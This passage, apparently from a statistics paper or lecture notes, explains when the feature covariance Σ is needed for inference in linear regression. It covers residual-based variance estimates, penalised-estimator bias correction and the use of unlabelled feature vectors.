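When p < n, one can often do without knowing Σ. The residuals of least squares give σ², and subtracting σ² from the variance of the responses gives s². The unpenalised estimates of a and e² do not involve Σ either, and regressing feature j on the others gives the factor (Σ⁻¹)ⱼⱼ in the standard error of a coefficient. Estimating test error does not require Σ at any ratio of p to n. Σ is needed mainly for penalised estimators, whose bias correction uses Σ⁻¹. An analyst who does not know Σ can use least squares instead, but this gives up the shorter intervals that a penalty allows and is not possible when p > n.

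Sparsity in Σ⁻¹ can make it possible to estimate the correction for the lasso. Additional feature vectors without responses also help, because Σ depends only on the features. With N such vectors, the accuracy of the estimated covariance depends on p/N instead of p/n.
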